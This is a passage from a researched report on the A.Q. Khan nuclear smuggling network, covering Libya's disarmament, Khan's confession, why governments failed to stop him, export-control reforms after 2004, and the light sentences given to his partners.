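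Bolton argued that the seizure played "a major, perhaps dispositive role" in this decision. Libya's purchases support his view, since it kept buying centrifuge parts throughout the talks. Scomi's consignments to Dubai continued until August, five months after Kusa's offer. Qadhafi may have hoped to improve relations while keeping a secret programme, or at least to keep the programme until he was sure of a deal. Salisbury thinks the seizure left Qadhafi fewer options. Lawler recalled that when American negotiators put the evidence to Libyan officials, the room went silent, and then the Libyans admitted that they had had a nuclear programme.

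On the other side, Kusa had offered to give up nuclear weapons seven months before the seizure. Libya had been trying to repair its relations with the West since the late 1990s, largely because sanctions were hurting its economy. Douglas Feith, an under secretary of defense, gave more weight to Qadhafi's fear after the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq. Corera says Libya decided to come clean "for its own reasons" and calls this a lucky break for the intelligence agencies.

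The sources disagree about whether Libya let American officials see its weapons sites before the seizure. Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary of state for verification, said that Libya admitted the first Americans in October, after the seizure. Corera dates the two secret visits by CIA and MI6 teams to September and December, and Gertz also puts the first visit before the seizure. DeSutter should have known the date, but she made the statement while promoting the Proliferation Security Initiative. If Corera and Gertz are right, Libya had started to open up before the seizure.

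The seizure probably affected how much Libya admitted. It did not start the negotiations, and losing 2.5 percent of the parts was no reason to abandon the programme. Corera says both visiting teams had trouble getting the Libyans to admit everything, partly because the Libyans feared that the Americans and British would use a full confession as grounds for an invasion. Tenet said the Libyans produced their weapon design only after his officers had convinced them that the CIA knew the nuclear programme was for weapons. Containers full of centrifuge parts would have made them much easier to convince. Nobody can say whether Qadhafi would have tried to keep the centrifuges if the ship had reached Tripoli, but he would have had a better chance of hiding them.

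Investigators learned more from Libya's confession. Tenet recalled in his memoirs, which Salisbury quotes, that CIA officers told the Libyans they thought Khan had charged $100 million, and the Libyans replied that they thought the price was $200 million. On 29 December Libya gave the IAEA a four-page outline of more than 20 years of undeclared nuclear work, and then let inspectors visit every location they asked to see. By May 2004 the IAEA had concluded that the procurement network was "of decisive importance" to Libya's programme.

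### Malaysia, Musharraf and Khan's confession

The seized parts were most useful for persuading other governments to act. Corera describes a long debate among American and British officials about how to stop Khan. One difficulty was convincing foreign governments that "this intelligence, this time, is real". After the failure to find weapons in Iraq, a secret CIA report would not have been enough for many of them.

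On 10 November 2003, CIA and MI6 officers met the head of the Malaysian police's Special Branch. They told him about Tahir and the boxes with Scomi's logo, and said that there was "intense interest" at the highest levels of their governments. Three days later the police briefed the prime minister, who ordered an investigation even though his son had a stake in Scomi. Boxes from one of its own factories would have been much harder for Malaysia to ignore than an allegation it could not check.

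Tenet had probably approached Pakistan before the seizure. Corera says that Tenet met Musharraf in a New York hotel room a few months before Libya's announcement and confronted him with details of Khan's activities. This was most likely in September, when heads of government gather in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Lawler says that Tenet had "absolutely incontrovertible evidence", according to Rediff's *I'm going to kill that son of a* (2025). He also says that Musharraf swore and threatened to kill Khan, though this account, like that of the sabotage, relies on Lawler's memory.

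Musharraf gave a different date, telling The New York Times that Washington had not provided evidence until October 2003, though he had first heard suspicions about Khan in February 2000. The State Department replied that it had been giving Pakistan information for years. *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets* reports both statements. Musharraf needed to explain why he hadn't acted sooner, while the Americans needed to show that they had alerted Pakistan. Both statements could be true if the earlier American information was too vague to count as evidence.

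Despite what Tenet showed him, Musharraf left Khan free for several more months, because Khan was a national hero and arresting him would have been unpopular. That changed at the end of January 2004, when Secretary of State Colin Powell called Musharraf. Albright and Hinderstein report that Powell told him the United States would make what it knew public within a few weeks, and that he needed to deal with Khan before then. By then Libya had publicly renounced its programme and given up its centrifuges, so Musharraf could no longer hope that the matter would stay secret, and Khan was soon in custody.

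On 4 February Khan appeared on television and admitted that he had helped Iran, Libya and North Korea. He apologised to the nation and maintained that he had acted without the government's approval, but many experts doubted that he had acted alone. Musharraf soon gave him a conditional pardon and confined him to his house in Islamabad. According to Corera, Khan's friends had negotiated these terms, and Khan had leverage because he had smuggled information about other people's involvement out of the country. If so, the pardon protected Pakistan's government as well as Khan. The White House did not complain about the pardon because it needed Musharraf's help against Al Qaeda.

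Mohamed ElBaradei, then the head of the IAEA, said the next day that the case "raises more questions than it answers". Investigators had few ways to answer them, because the IAEA and the CIA could only send Khan questions through the Pakistani authorities. One question was whether he had an unidentified customer. Towards the end of the network's operation, Western intelligence had overheard its businessmen saying that Khan had found another buyer. When Corera described this in 2006, the agencies were still not sure who the buyer was.

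## Why was the network not stopped earlier?

Khan confessed in February 2004, nearly thirty years after a colleague in Amsterdam first tried to report him. In the meantime, several governments learned a good deal about what he was buying and, later, selling. Some warnings had no effect because officials did not understand them, and others because acting on them would have meant giving up something officials valued more.

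### Frits Veerman's reports

Frits Veerman was a technical photographer at FDO, the engineering firm where Khan worked. He later told investigators that in mid-1975 Khan had asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. That year Veerman made two anonymous calls to FDO's parent company and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. In 1976 he raised the matter with his manager, but only in general terms, because the manager got on well with Khan.

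This chronology comes from the Dutch interior ministry's memo *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021). The ministry could not establish whether Veerman named Khan on the telephone. Veerman first gave a detailed account in September 1976, nine months after Khan had left for Pakistan. He gave it to the parent company's management and an official of the BVD, the Dutch security service at the time.

In mid-1977 Khan wrote to Veerman asking for photographs of state secrets, and Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. According to a 1979 BVD report, Veerman said that someone at the firm had asked him several times to hand over the letter and suggested burning it, because it could harm FDO if the police got it. He refused. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job on 1 July 1978.

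In 1986 the national ombudsman found that Veerman's dismissal had no direct connection with what he had told the BVD. In July 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded instead that FDO had probably dismissed him because of his reports, and recognised him as a whistleblower. He died seven months later. Veerman also blamed the government. He remembered about 30 interviews with the BVD and the police, but the interior ministry found records of only three with the BVD and one with the police. The ministry was answering a complaint against the state, and many of the old files no longer exist, but Veerman's account had also changed over the years.

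Listening to him probably would not have stopped Khan, because officials already had their own suspicions. According to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO in 1972, because he kept asking about technical matters outside his own projects. He still had 16 days of unsupervised access to the German designs at Almelo in late 1974. The following year, a security official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had him moved off centrifuge work. In January 2006, justice minister Piet Hein Donner told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that a limited investigation at the time had found no grounds to do more.

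### The Dutch case against Khan

According to Kernenergie in Nederland, prosecutors announced a case in February 1981 but issued no arrest warrant, because Pakistan would not have extradited Khan. The case rested on two letters in which he had asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge components, according to *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005), by the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel. Prosecutors did not charge him with taking the centrifuge designs.

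The appeal court declared the summons void in March 1985 without questioning the evidence, so prosecutors could have tried again. Donner said they saw no point while Khan remained in Pakistan, and that a new summons might also have gone to the wrong address. But Khan visited the Netherlands several times after he moved away. Stop Wapenhandel cites a radio report that the head of the BVD approved at least one visit. Another broadcast, VPRO's *Rol Nederland bij ontwikkeling atoombom Midden-Oosten*, says Khan came in 1992 against the government's wishes.

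According to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, Ruud Lubbers said in August 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go in 1975 so that it could follow him, and that they had dropped the later case at its request too. Lubbers was economics minister in 1975 and prime minister when Khan's conviction was overturned. The State Department declined to comment, Rediff reported. Donner told parliament that the ministry's files contained no sign of American interference.

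Lubbers was in a position to know, but his story also excuses his own inaction. An American newspaper had already reported that the CIA twice held the Dutch back, though it dated the first occasion to the late 1970s. By then Khan lived in Pakistan, so the Dutch could have arrested him only on a visit. The claim is plausible because American agencies later chose to watch Khan rather than stop him, but nobody has produced a document to support it.

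The court file might have helped, but it has disappeared. When two of the original judges asked to see it in January 2004, the archivist could not find it. In its *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005), the national archive inspectorate (Rijksarchiefinspectie) thought somebody might have destroyed the file but could not rule out other possibilities. It found similar gaps in record-keeping elsewhere. Donner argued that a criminal file was the last place to look for traces of a foreign intelligence service, and if he was right, the file's loss is poor evidence of a cover-up.

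### Signs that Khan was selling

The Dutch warnings concerned what Khan took for use in Pakistan's own programme. Evidence that he was supplying other countries reached Western governments from 1989. The dates below come from Albright and Hinderstein and the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005), which draws on interviews with officials and a British government inquiry.

| Date | What governments or inspectors learned | Response |
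|---|---|---|
| 1989 | The CIA heard that Khan was giving Iran centrifuge designs and parts | Officials later came to think the link had lapsed |
| Mid-1990s | IAEA inspectors discovered Khan's 1990 offer to Iraq | Iraq said nothing had arrived; Khan kept his post |
| Late 1998 | American intelligence found signs that Khan was trading enrichment technology for North Korean missiles | An American envoy raised it with Pakistan's prime minister, who denied it |
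| April 2000 | Intelligence linked Khan to enrichment equipment for a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya | The agencies kept watching |
| September 2000 | They learned that the network was mass-producing centrifuge parts | They kept watching |
| March 2002 | They placed its base in Dubai and its factories in Malaysia | They kept watching |
| January 2003 | British officials judged it dangerous to let Khan go on | The seizure of the Libyan cargo, nine months later |

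Robert Einhorn, a senior American counter-proliferation official, read about the Iranian link when he joined the State Department's nonproliferation bureau in 1991. He told the newspaper that his colleagues thought Iran was looking mainly to Russia for nuclear supplies, and that they knew Khan travelled a lot but assumed he was buying. That was a reasonable guess about a man who had spent fifteen years importing centrifuge equipment, but it was wrong. The offer to Iraq should have cast doubt on it, since Khan was plainly the seller in that case. But the offer had apparently come to nothing, and it was several years old when inspectors found it.

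### Afghanistan and American aid

US laws were supposed to make Pakistan choose between American aid and a bomb. In April 1979 President Carter cut off aid under the Symington Amendment, which barred it to countries that imported enrichment equipment without accepting full inspection. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the main channel for American help to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed President Reagan to waive the ban. Through the 1980s Pakistan received about $600 million a year in military and economic assistance, according to the Los Angeles Times.

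Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, the president had to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, or aid would stop. Presidents kept certifying this until 1990. Corera, in his Carnegie Council talk, says it was "pretty obvious" by then that Pakistan had the bomb, and that many people in Congress felt the administration had lied to them. A former CIA officer told the Los Angeles Times that the Reagan administration had "incontrovertible" knowledge of Pakistan's progress and of Khan's part in the purchasing. The legal test was whether Pakistan possessed a device, so a president could also certify with a fairly clear conscience while Pakistan kept buying what it needed to build one.

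The first President Bush reimposed sanctions on Pakistan in 1990, once the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. The timing is strong evidence that aid had continued because of the war, more than because of any doubt about the intelligence.

But Afghanistan cannot explain why the network was not stopped in the 1990s, when Pakistan mattered much less to Washington. In those years Khan shipped centrifuges to Iran, dealt with North Korea and made his agreement with Libya. American officials had stopped paying close attention, and they may also have had less to threaten Pakistan with, because sanctions had already cut off its aid.

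After the attacks of September 2001, the United States needed Pakistan again, now against Al Qaeda and the Taliban, and President George W. Bush waived the nuclear sanctions within two weeks. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that they were reluctant to do anything that might put Pakistan's help at risk. By early 2005 Congress had approved $3 billion in aid over five years, which is again $600 million a year, not adjusted for inflation. The need for Pakistan's help made it harder to confront the country, but it can't be the original reason for leaving Khan alone, because the agencies had been watching his Libyan business since at least April 2000, well over a year before the attacks.

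### Watching and waiting

Einhorn, who left office in August 2001, said American officials could have stopped the network "as we knew it, at any time". They debated whether to act at once or to learn enough to "pull it up by the roots later", and they chose to wait.

There were serious reasons to wait. The agencies did not know all of the network's suppliers and customers, and those they missed could have carried on. Acting on an intercepted message can also reveal the interception. A former intelligence officer said the National Security Agency, which eavesdrops on foreign communications, might lose a collection system worth millions of dollars this way. It was also unclear what action to take. According to Corera, American and British officials considered blowing up some of the plants in Malaysia but rejected the idea. Khan himself was in Pakistan, protected by a nuclear-armed government.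 Other officials disagreed with Einhorn and said the intelligence of 2000 and 2001 was too limited to act on at all.

The most serious known consequence of not stopping the network earlier was the spread of a nuclear weapon design. According to the Los Angeles Times, Khan sold the design to Libya at least 18 months after American and British agencies had concluded that he was running a smuggling ring and had identified Libya as a suspected customer. The documents, which Libya later handed over, included about 100 production drawings for a warhead that China had tested in 1966. Two weapons specialists who examined them called them an excellent starting point for anyone trying to build an atomic warhead.

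Much of Libya's equipment also arrived while the agencies were watching, but Libya gave it up, so that part of the damage was temporary. Documents are harder to recover because people can copy them. Corera says that from 2002 members of the network were putting their centrifuge designs on CDs in Dubai, and that nobody knew where the copies had gone.

John Wolf, an assistant secretary of state, called the Khan case "a textbook case of government doing things right", but he was unsure whether the Americans or British had known about the weapon design before Libya gave up its programme. If they had not, they had watched the network for two years without discovering the most dangerous thing it sold. George Perkovich, a nonproliferation expert at the Carnegie Endowment, said he didn't see what anyone had gained by waiting.

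That judgment is too harsh for 2000, when the agencies knew of one probable customer and had only begun to understand how the orders worked. It is fairer after mid-2002, when they had concluded that the network was central to a Libyan weapons programme. The network's members had also noticed the surveillance, and that summer they began shredding papers and deleting emails. Waiting was becoming more dangerous, and the evidence that officials hoped to gather by waiting was being destroyed. The Malaysian factory began shipping parts in December 2002, so there was probably something to seize well before October 2003. Officials who credit their patience with Libya's change of course were also partly lucky, because Libya itself had opened the talks.

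### Did Khan act alone?

Stopping Khan inside Pakistan was up to the Pakistani government. In January 1999 Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, asked Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif in Islamabad to end the nuclear trade with North Korea. Sharif answered that Pakistan and North Korea cooperated only on conventional arms. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier not related to A.Q. Khan, told the Los Angeles Times that the American warnings were "very vague" and that Pakistan would have acted on real evidence. The United States was cautious in its warnings to protect its sources, which gave Pakistan an excuse for not acting, whether or not that excuse was honest.

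Musharraf said the network was not stopped earlier because nobody in government knew about it. In January 2004 he said that the scientists had "moved around with full autonomy" and that the bomb programme could not have succeeded otherwise, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation* (2005). The political scientist Christopher Clary reached a similar conclusion in a master's thesis for a US military college. Dawn quotes him as finding "no proof" that the state knew of the transfers and arguing that they were too dangerous and brought Pakistan too little benefit. FAS's *A Study of the AQ Khan Network* summarises Clary's account, in which Khan's business grew out of part of Pakistan's own purchasing network and eventually suppliers, material, enrichment technology and warhead designs were all outside state control.

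Some evidence supports this view. Feroz Khan says A.Q. Khan asked for and received an unlimited budget and answered to nobody. According to Corera, A.Q. Khan was not present at the 1987 sale to Iran, which European businessmen seem largely to have driven, and he received less than a quarter of the money. The sale looks much more like private trade than state policy. After taking power in October 1999, Musharraf imposed the first audit requirements on the laboratory, and he removed A.Q. Khan from its leadership in 2001.

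But some of the evidence for Khan's autonomy may come from the same people. Clary writes in the notes to his 2023 article in *The Nonproliferation Review* that he worked at the Naval Postgraduate School at the same time as Feroz Khan and went with him to early interviews for Feroz Khan's history of the Pakistani bomb. Clary is also less trusting of A.Q. Khan in a summary of his work on the televised confession, where he contrasts the clear admission that Khan had initiated the transfers with the "less forthcoming" explanation that they were errors of judgement made in good faith.

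ORF America's *The collective complicity for AQ Khan* calls the rogue network a "useful fiction". It argues that financial flows, public notices and officials' recollections suggest widespread complicity among Pakistan's civilian and military leaders. ORF America belongs to an Indian think tank, so its hostility to Pakistan's account is unsurprising, but American specialists had similar doubts. Paul Leventhal, founding president of the Nuclear Control Institute, said it "borders on the incredible" that the army's leaders did not know. Khan's laboratory also reportedly advertised centrifuges so openly that officials should have noticed. According to Jim Walsh of Harvard, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, it handed out colour brochures for them at arms fairs.

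Corera takes a position in between and judges each deal separately. He thinks Pakistani officials had "a pretty good idea" of the exchange with North Korea, whereas the Libyan deal was closer to private business. Khan's laboratory was competing with the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission to build missiles. The commission worked with China, and Khan turned to North Korea. His superiors may have told him to do whatever it took to get a missile, without ordering him to trade centrifuges for it or asking what he gave in return.

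This is the most convincing of the three accounts. Clary's argument that the state had little to gain makes sense for Libya but is much weaker for North Korea, whose missiles Pakistan wanted. The complicity account has the opposite weakness, because knowledge of one deal does not prove knowledge of all. Even if Musharraf was right that nobody knew, by his own explanation the state had arranged not to know. After Talbott's visit in 1999, the state also had a specific reason to check.

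### Scattered evidence and laws that did not fit

No government had all the evidence about Khan. The Dutch knew what he had seen at Almelo, the British knew about the inverters, and IAEA inspectors found the offer to Iraq. But European agencies were already watching the businessmen who later sold to Iran and Libya, and Corera says the agencies monitored telephones and order books. One businessman told Corera he knew somebody was observing every deal he did with Khan. In these cases officials had access to much of the evidence, but they were looking for goods going to Pakistan and did not notice when the same men found other customers.

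The legal obstacles were harder to overcome. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building a bomb broke no treaty commitment. Donner told the Dutch Tweede Kamer that suspicion of spying was not enough for a prosecution in the 1970s, and that hard evidence emerged only when Pakistan's enrichment project became known in 1979. Even in 2006, helping another country to develop a nuclear weapon was not a separate crime in the Netherlands. When MPs proposed making it one, Donner objected that such a law could also apply to people who had helped France, Britain or the United States. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the economics minister, added that a licensing system cannot easily control knowledge in someone's head.

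Perkovich (2006), in a review of Corera's book, warns that treating Khan as uniquely evil hides such flaws in the international system. The warning is fair, but better laws would mainly have helped against his suppliers in Europe. They would not have reached Khan in Pakistan, where his government could refuse to hand him over.

### Failures of knowledge and failures of will

The Dutch failed to stop Khan in 1975 mostly because they knew too little. Officials were suspicious enough to move him to other work, but Corera says people in Europe did not believe that a country like Pakistan could master enrichment. If Lubbers was right about the CIA, there was also a decision to let Khan go. FDO's later treatment of Veerman was not due to ignorance.

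By 1979 the United States knew what Pakistan was building and roughly how it was buying the parts, but for the next decade it put the war in Afghanistan first. This was a deliberate choice, and it may have been the right one given what American leaders thought was at stake in that war. In the 1990s, as before 1979, the failure was mainly that officials knew too little, though they had received enough clues to look harder. From 2000 onwards the agencies knew enough to act but disagreed about when to do so.

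The 1980s were probably the best chance to stop Khan's exports, because governments could have acted without knowing about them. Putting his European suppliers out of business for their sales to Pakistan would have weakened the same group before it found other customers. This might not have prevented the 1987 sale to Iran, which consisted mostly of drawings, but it would have made the Libyan order much harder to fill, since many of the people who organised it had learned the trade by supplying Pakistan.

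## What did governments change after 2004, and did covert procurement stop?

Khan's confession in February 2004 led to new export rules. The United Nations Security Council passed a binding resolution in April, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its guidelines in May. Prosecutions of the network's members took years and mostly ended in suspended sentences. Meanwhile, Iran and North Korea kept buying for their own programmes.

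### Countries without export laws

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines were voluntary, and neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the group. Albright and Hinderstein write that the network exploited Malaysia's weak export controls. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 28 April 2004 was meant to close this gap. It requires every UN member to outlaw private attempts to make, acquire or pass on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control exports, transshipment and brokering of related goods. Brokering needed its own rule because a broker like Tahir could arrange a sale between two countries without exporting anything himself.

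Pakistan passed an export control law in September 2004, with prison terms of up to 14 years. The United Arab Emirates followed in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. Pakistan detained many people over the scandal, but Albright and Hinderstein reported in 2005 that it had prosecuted none of them. In 2012 Albright and Rietz reported that half a dozen of Khan's main lieutenants and accomplices had still never faced justice.

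By late 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported on what they had done or planned to do under the resolution, according to the 1540 Committee (2025), the Security Council body that monitors its implementation. These reports are weak evidence of enforcement. South Africa's controls had looked complete on paper, but Tradefin still built Libya's piping system there.

The committee is also poorly equipped to check. A United Nations summary of a Council meeting in August 2025 mentions vacancies in the committee's group of experts and training courses that had resumed only in 2024, after a four-year break. In March 2026 the United States had to give the committee's annual briefing because the Council had not yet appointed a chair. *1540 in Focus* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), calls the committee's first technical guide to national export controls a "key milestone".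 The guide is voluntary and came out more than twenty years after the resolution.

Resolution 1540 was aimed at private sellers. It does much less about a government that buys or sells for itself.

### Unlisted goods and goods in transit

In May 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted its catch-all rule for goods too ordinary to appear on any control list, such as Emerson's inverters and most of Scomi's aluminium. British officials had no legal means to stop Pakistan's first order for inverters, and such a rule could have given them one. The rule would probably have made no difference to the aluminium, because Scomi's staff had no suspicions to report. The group's members keep their refusals confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often the rule has stopped a sale.

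The Proliferation Security Initiative dealt with goods that had already left port. More than 100 governments have endorsed it, and the United States has signed agreements with countries such as Liberia and Panama, where many ships are registered, to speed up permission to board. These agreements improve on the situation in 2003, when Washington had to ask the BBC China's owner for help. But China has stayed out of the initiative, and governments still need to know which ship to stop. Salisbury, writing for RUSI in 2023, said there had been no interdiction as significant as that of the BBC China in the twenty years since. That could mean fewer large cargoes were moving, or that governments found fewer of them.

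### More access for inspectors

The IAEA had drawn up its Additional Protocol in 1997, after inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme. States that accept it must tell the agency where they make centrifuge rotors, even if the site holds no uranium, and report exports of trigger-list equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the protocol, or an equivalent regional arrangement, a condition for selling enrichment technology.

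Libya started applying the protocol in December 2003, and by September 2008 inspectors had used its wider access rights there eight times, according to the IAEA. Iran applied it voluntarily from late 2003 until February 2006, and again from 2016 until February 2021, but stopped both times during a dispute. North Korea has not let inspectors in since 2009. The protocol has therefore worked best in Libya, which had already decided to give up its programme.

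The IAEA also set up a small unit in 2004 to study nuclear trade. In the Libyan case, several governments helped it trace the supply routes, and Libya gave it details of the payments it had made. South Africa's non-proliferation council said in a statement published by the government that the country's case against Gerhard Wisser had shown the value of the IAEA and of sharing information. But the agency has no police powers and can investigate suppliers only through the governments of the countries where they work.

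### What happened to Khan's partners

Courts convicted six of the nine people in the table below, and none of the six went to prison after being sentenced. The South African outcomes come from the National Prosecuting Authority (2007), the Mail & Guardian and Oneindia (2007), and the Swiss outcomes from Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail*. The German outcome comes from a 2008 diplomatic cable from the US Consulate in Frankfurt, *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal*. The information on Tahir's detention comes from the Taipei Times (2008), and the information on Griffin from the Export Law Blog.

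| Person | Part in the Libyan order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gotthard Lerch | Helped design and produce the piping system | Germany, 2008: five and a half years, with no further time in prison |
| Gerhard Wisser | Recruited the manufacturer of the piping | South Africa, 2007: 18 years, all suspended, plus three years' correctional supervision |
| Daniel Geiges | Improved the drawings | South Africa, 2008: 13 years, suspended |
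| Johan Meyer | Built the piping system | Became a state witness |
| Urs Tinner | Supervised production in Malaysia | Switzerland, 2012: 50 months, already served |
| Marco Tinner | Supplied machine tools | Switzerland, 2012: 41 months, already served |
| Friedrich Tinner | Arranged valves and other parts | Switzerland, 2012: two years, suspended |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Managed the order | Malaysia: four years' detention without charge, until June 2008 |
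| Peter Griffin | Accused of planning Libya's workshop, which he denies | Questioned in Britain in 2005, never charged |

Wisser's plea also covered earlier work for Pakistan. In 1994 and 1995 he made and exported three autoclaves, heated pressure vessels that can feed uranium hexafluoride into an enrichment plant. He also forged order forms to get German vacuum equipment. He had therefore been supplying a nuclear weapons programme for years before Tahir offered him a commission in Dubai, which makes it even harder to believe that he thought Libya's piping was for purifying water.

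Malaysia freed Tahir under a night curfew and made him report to the police every week. The home minister said Tahir was not a threat and four years had been long enough to investigate him, according to Lanka Business Online. Griffin says Tahir framed him with forged documents. Griffin was also a witness against Lerch, and said he had once walked into Tahir's office and found Lerch shouting for his money.

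Khan never stood trial. In 2008 Pakistan relaxed his house arrest, and he took back his confession, telling journalists that Musharraf had made him a scapegoat. He died in 2021.

In January 2009 the United States imposed sanctions on Khan, 12 associates and three companies. The sanctions barred them from doing business with the American government or private American firms, according to Capital FM's *Obama must up fight against nuclear trade* (2009). The US State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) says the sanctions followed a review lasting several years and should warn off others. They can't have done much to the network, which the department already believed had stopped operating. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the Tinners were not on the list. The United States removed Tahir from the list in December 2019, according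 to the State Department's *Consideration of Buhary Seyed Abu (BSA) Tahir's Request To Terminate Sanctions* (2019), which gives no reason.

### Why the sentences were light

Prosecutors had trouble proving what the suppliers knew. In Germany, the War Weapons Control Act allowed up to 15 years in prison for serious offences, but the government could not show Lerch had knowingly taken part in Libya's weapons programme, according to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*. The court instead convicted him of breaking export regulations. DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008) reports that a prosecutor said Lerch had not been a member of Khan's network, although Lerch admitted a long association with Khan. In Switzerland, an engineer accused of helping the Tinners fought his conviction and won, and the court awarded him 35,000 francs in compensation, according to Swissinfo's *Tinner assistant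 acquitted in nuclear smuggling case*.

The evidence was also scattered across countries that did not always share it. One of Lerch's prosecutors, Sigrid Hegmann, told American diplomats that Germany had sent 15 requests for legal help and that only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had properly responded. The United States and Britain were among those that answered partly or not at all. South Africa's refusal did the most damage, because much of the evidence was probably there. Yet South African prosecutors thanked six foreign governments, including the United States and Britain, for their help in the case against Wisser. So at least some governments could share evidence but did so selectively.

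Secrecy also hindered prosecutions. Lerch's first trial, in Mannheim in 2006, collapsed after the court found that the German government had withheld documents, according to DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia*. The resulting delays helped the defendants. The court at Lerch's second trial took a year off his sentence because the case had lasted almost four years, and he had already spent 22 months in custody. Swiss prosecutors dropped some charges against the Tinners because the time limit had passed, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Charges filed in the Tinner case*. By then, a plea bargain was often the safest way to get any conviction.

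Taking the suppliers' money worked better than trying to imprison them. Lerch had to pay 3.5 million euros, roughly what he was thought to have earned from the network. Slebos's fine in the 1980s was tiny compared with his profits. The Tinners may have kept more of their money than Lerch did. Albright and Rietz, who attended their trial, report evidence that the family received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir. The judges suspected that some of this was still hidden, but the Swiss government had destroyed most of the financial records.

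### Why Switzerland destroyed the Tinner files

The Tinners had also worked for the CIA. On 18 June 2003 they signed a million-dollar contract with one of its front companies, Big Black River Technologies. The last Malaysian shipment left for Dubai two months later, which fits the theory that the CIA learned about the BBC China's cargo from Urs Tinner. Friedrich told the court that he had made the first contact himself, and implied that the family started working for the agency only in 2003, but journalists had dated Urs's recruitment to 2000 or 2001. The judges thought the Tinners had cooperated mainly out of fear and for money, when Tahir was paying them late.

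After Switzerland opened its investigation in 2004, senior American officials pressed it to treat the Tinner family leniently and not to prosecute CIA officers for operating on Swiss soil. On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, decided to destroy everything investigators had seized from the Tinners. Albright and Rietz put the total at about 900,000 files. The government said it made the decision because the files included plans for nuclear weapons, which might fall into the wrong hands.

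In *Fall Tinner* (2009), the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, found the decision to destroy the plans disproportionate. The justice ministry had known about the plans since July 2006, but the cabinet did not consider the danger they posed until 16 months later. The committee found no specific threat at that point and thought the government could have guarded the plans better. Officials had not separated the ordinary evidence from the plans in time, so the government destroyed both. The cabinet also expected that destroying the evidence would probably end the criminal case.

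According to Hirter's *Causa Tinner*, some claimed that the CIA had demanded the destruction to protect its informants. American pressure clearly mattered, but the committee found that Washington had suggested giving the weapon plans to a nuclear-armed state, with Swiss prosecutors keeping access to them, and that the cabinet never discussed this offer. The cabinet seems to have wanted to satisfy the Americans without handing them Swiss files, and to be rid of an awkward trial.

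The case survived the destruction because other governments and the IAEA had copies and the Swiss had overlooked some of their own. The head of the federal police forbade his officers to help the investigating judge collect copies, but prosecutors still found enough evidence to charge the family. The court thought the agreed sentences were too low but accepted them because a full trial might have failed for lack of the missing evidence. Swissinfo reported that the government destroyed the remaining copies after the verdicts became final in 2013, except for a few enrichment documents that it gave to the IAEA.

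### Designs on computers

Some of the designs in the Tinner files were more advanced than the one Khan sold to Libya. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, June 2008) reported that they were for smaller warheads, which would have fitted on Iranian and North Korean missiles. Albright writes that Pakistani officials were shocked when the IAEA told them about the designs, because they realised that these must have come from their own arsenal. The Tinners had apparently not mentioned the designs to the CIA. A senior IAEA official doubted that the family had the only copies.

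Three months later the IAEA warned that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". It was referring to centrifuge designs and, "more disturbing", to weapon designs. Iran and North Korea have both denied receiving weapon designs from Khan, and there is no public proof that either has the ones from Switzerland. A buyer would still need highly enriched uranium or plutonium to build a weapon from the designs. But no reform since 2004 can recover a copied file, so the spread of these designs may be the most lasting damage the network did.

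### Iran's pressure gauges

In December 2006 the Security Council banned all countries from selling Iran enrichment equipment, but Iran continued to buy abroad. One of the best-documented cases concerns pressure transducers, precise gauges that measure the gas pressure in a cascade. An American company, MKS Instruments, made them, and exporting them required a licence.

From 2009 a Chinese trader, Sihai Cheng, helped send hundreds of these gauges to Iran through China. An employee of the manufacturer's Shanghai subsidiary was involved. Some licences named real Chinese customers who did not receive the goods, and others named a front company. Photographs of the Natanz plant later showed gauges of this make attached to the centrifuges. British police arrested Cheng in 2014. He pleaded guilty in Boston, and in January 2016 the court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

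The fraud worked because nobody checked carefully enough where the gauges went after they reached China. Neither Resolution 1540 nor the catch-all rule addressed that weakness. The gauges were on the control list, and American officials had licensed their export. Pakistan's buyers had used cover firms and false destinations in much the same way thirty years earlier, but this time the goods went through a trader in China rather than Khan's middlemen in Europe and Dubai. Iran's order was also much narrower than Libya's, because Iran already made most of its centrifuge parts and needed only what its workshops could not produce.

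Cheng's sentence was longer than the time any of Khan's partners spent in custody, so long sentences for this kind of trade are possible when the case is simple enough. The United States could have Cheng extradited, the product was American, and he had clearly broken US licensing law. Prosecutors of the Khan network often had to prove what a supplier in one country knew about a customer in another.

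### North Korea's stolen money

The Security Council has banned nuclear trade with North Korea since 2006. A UN panel of experts investigated violations and reported on them twice a year until it ended on 30 April 2024, after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate.

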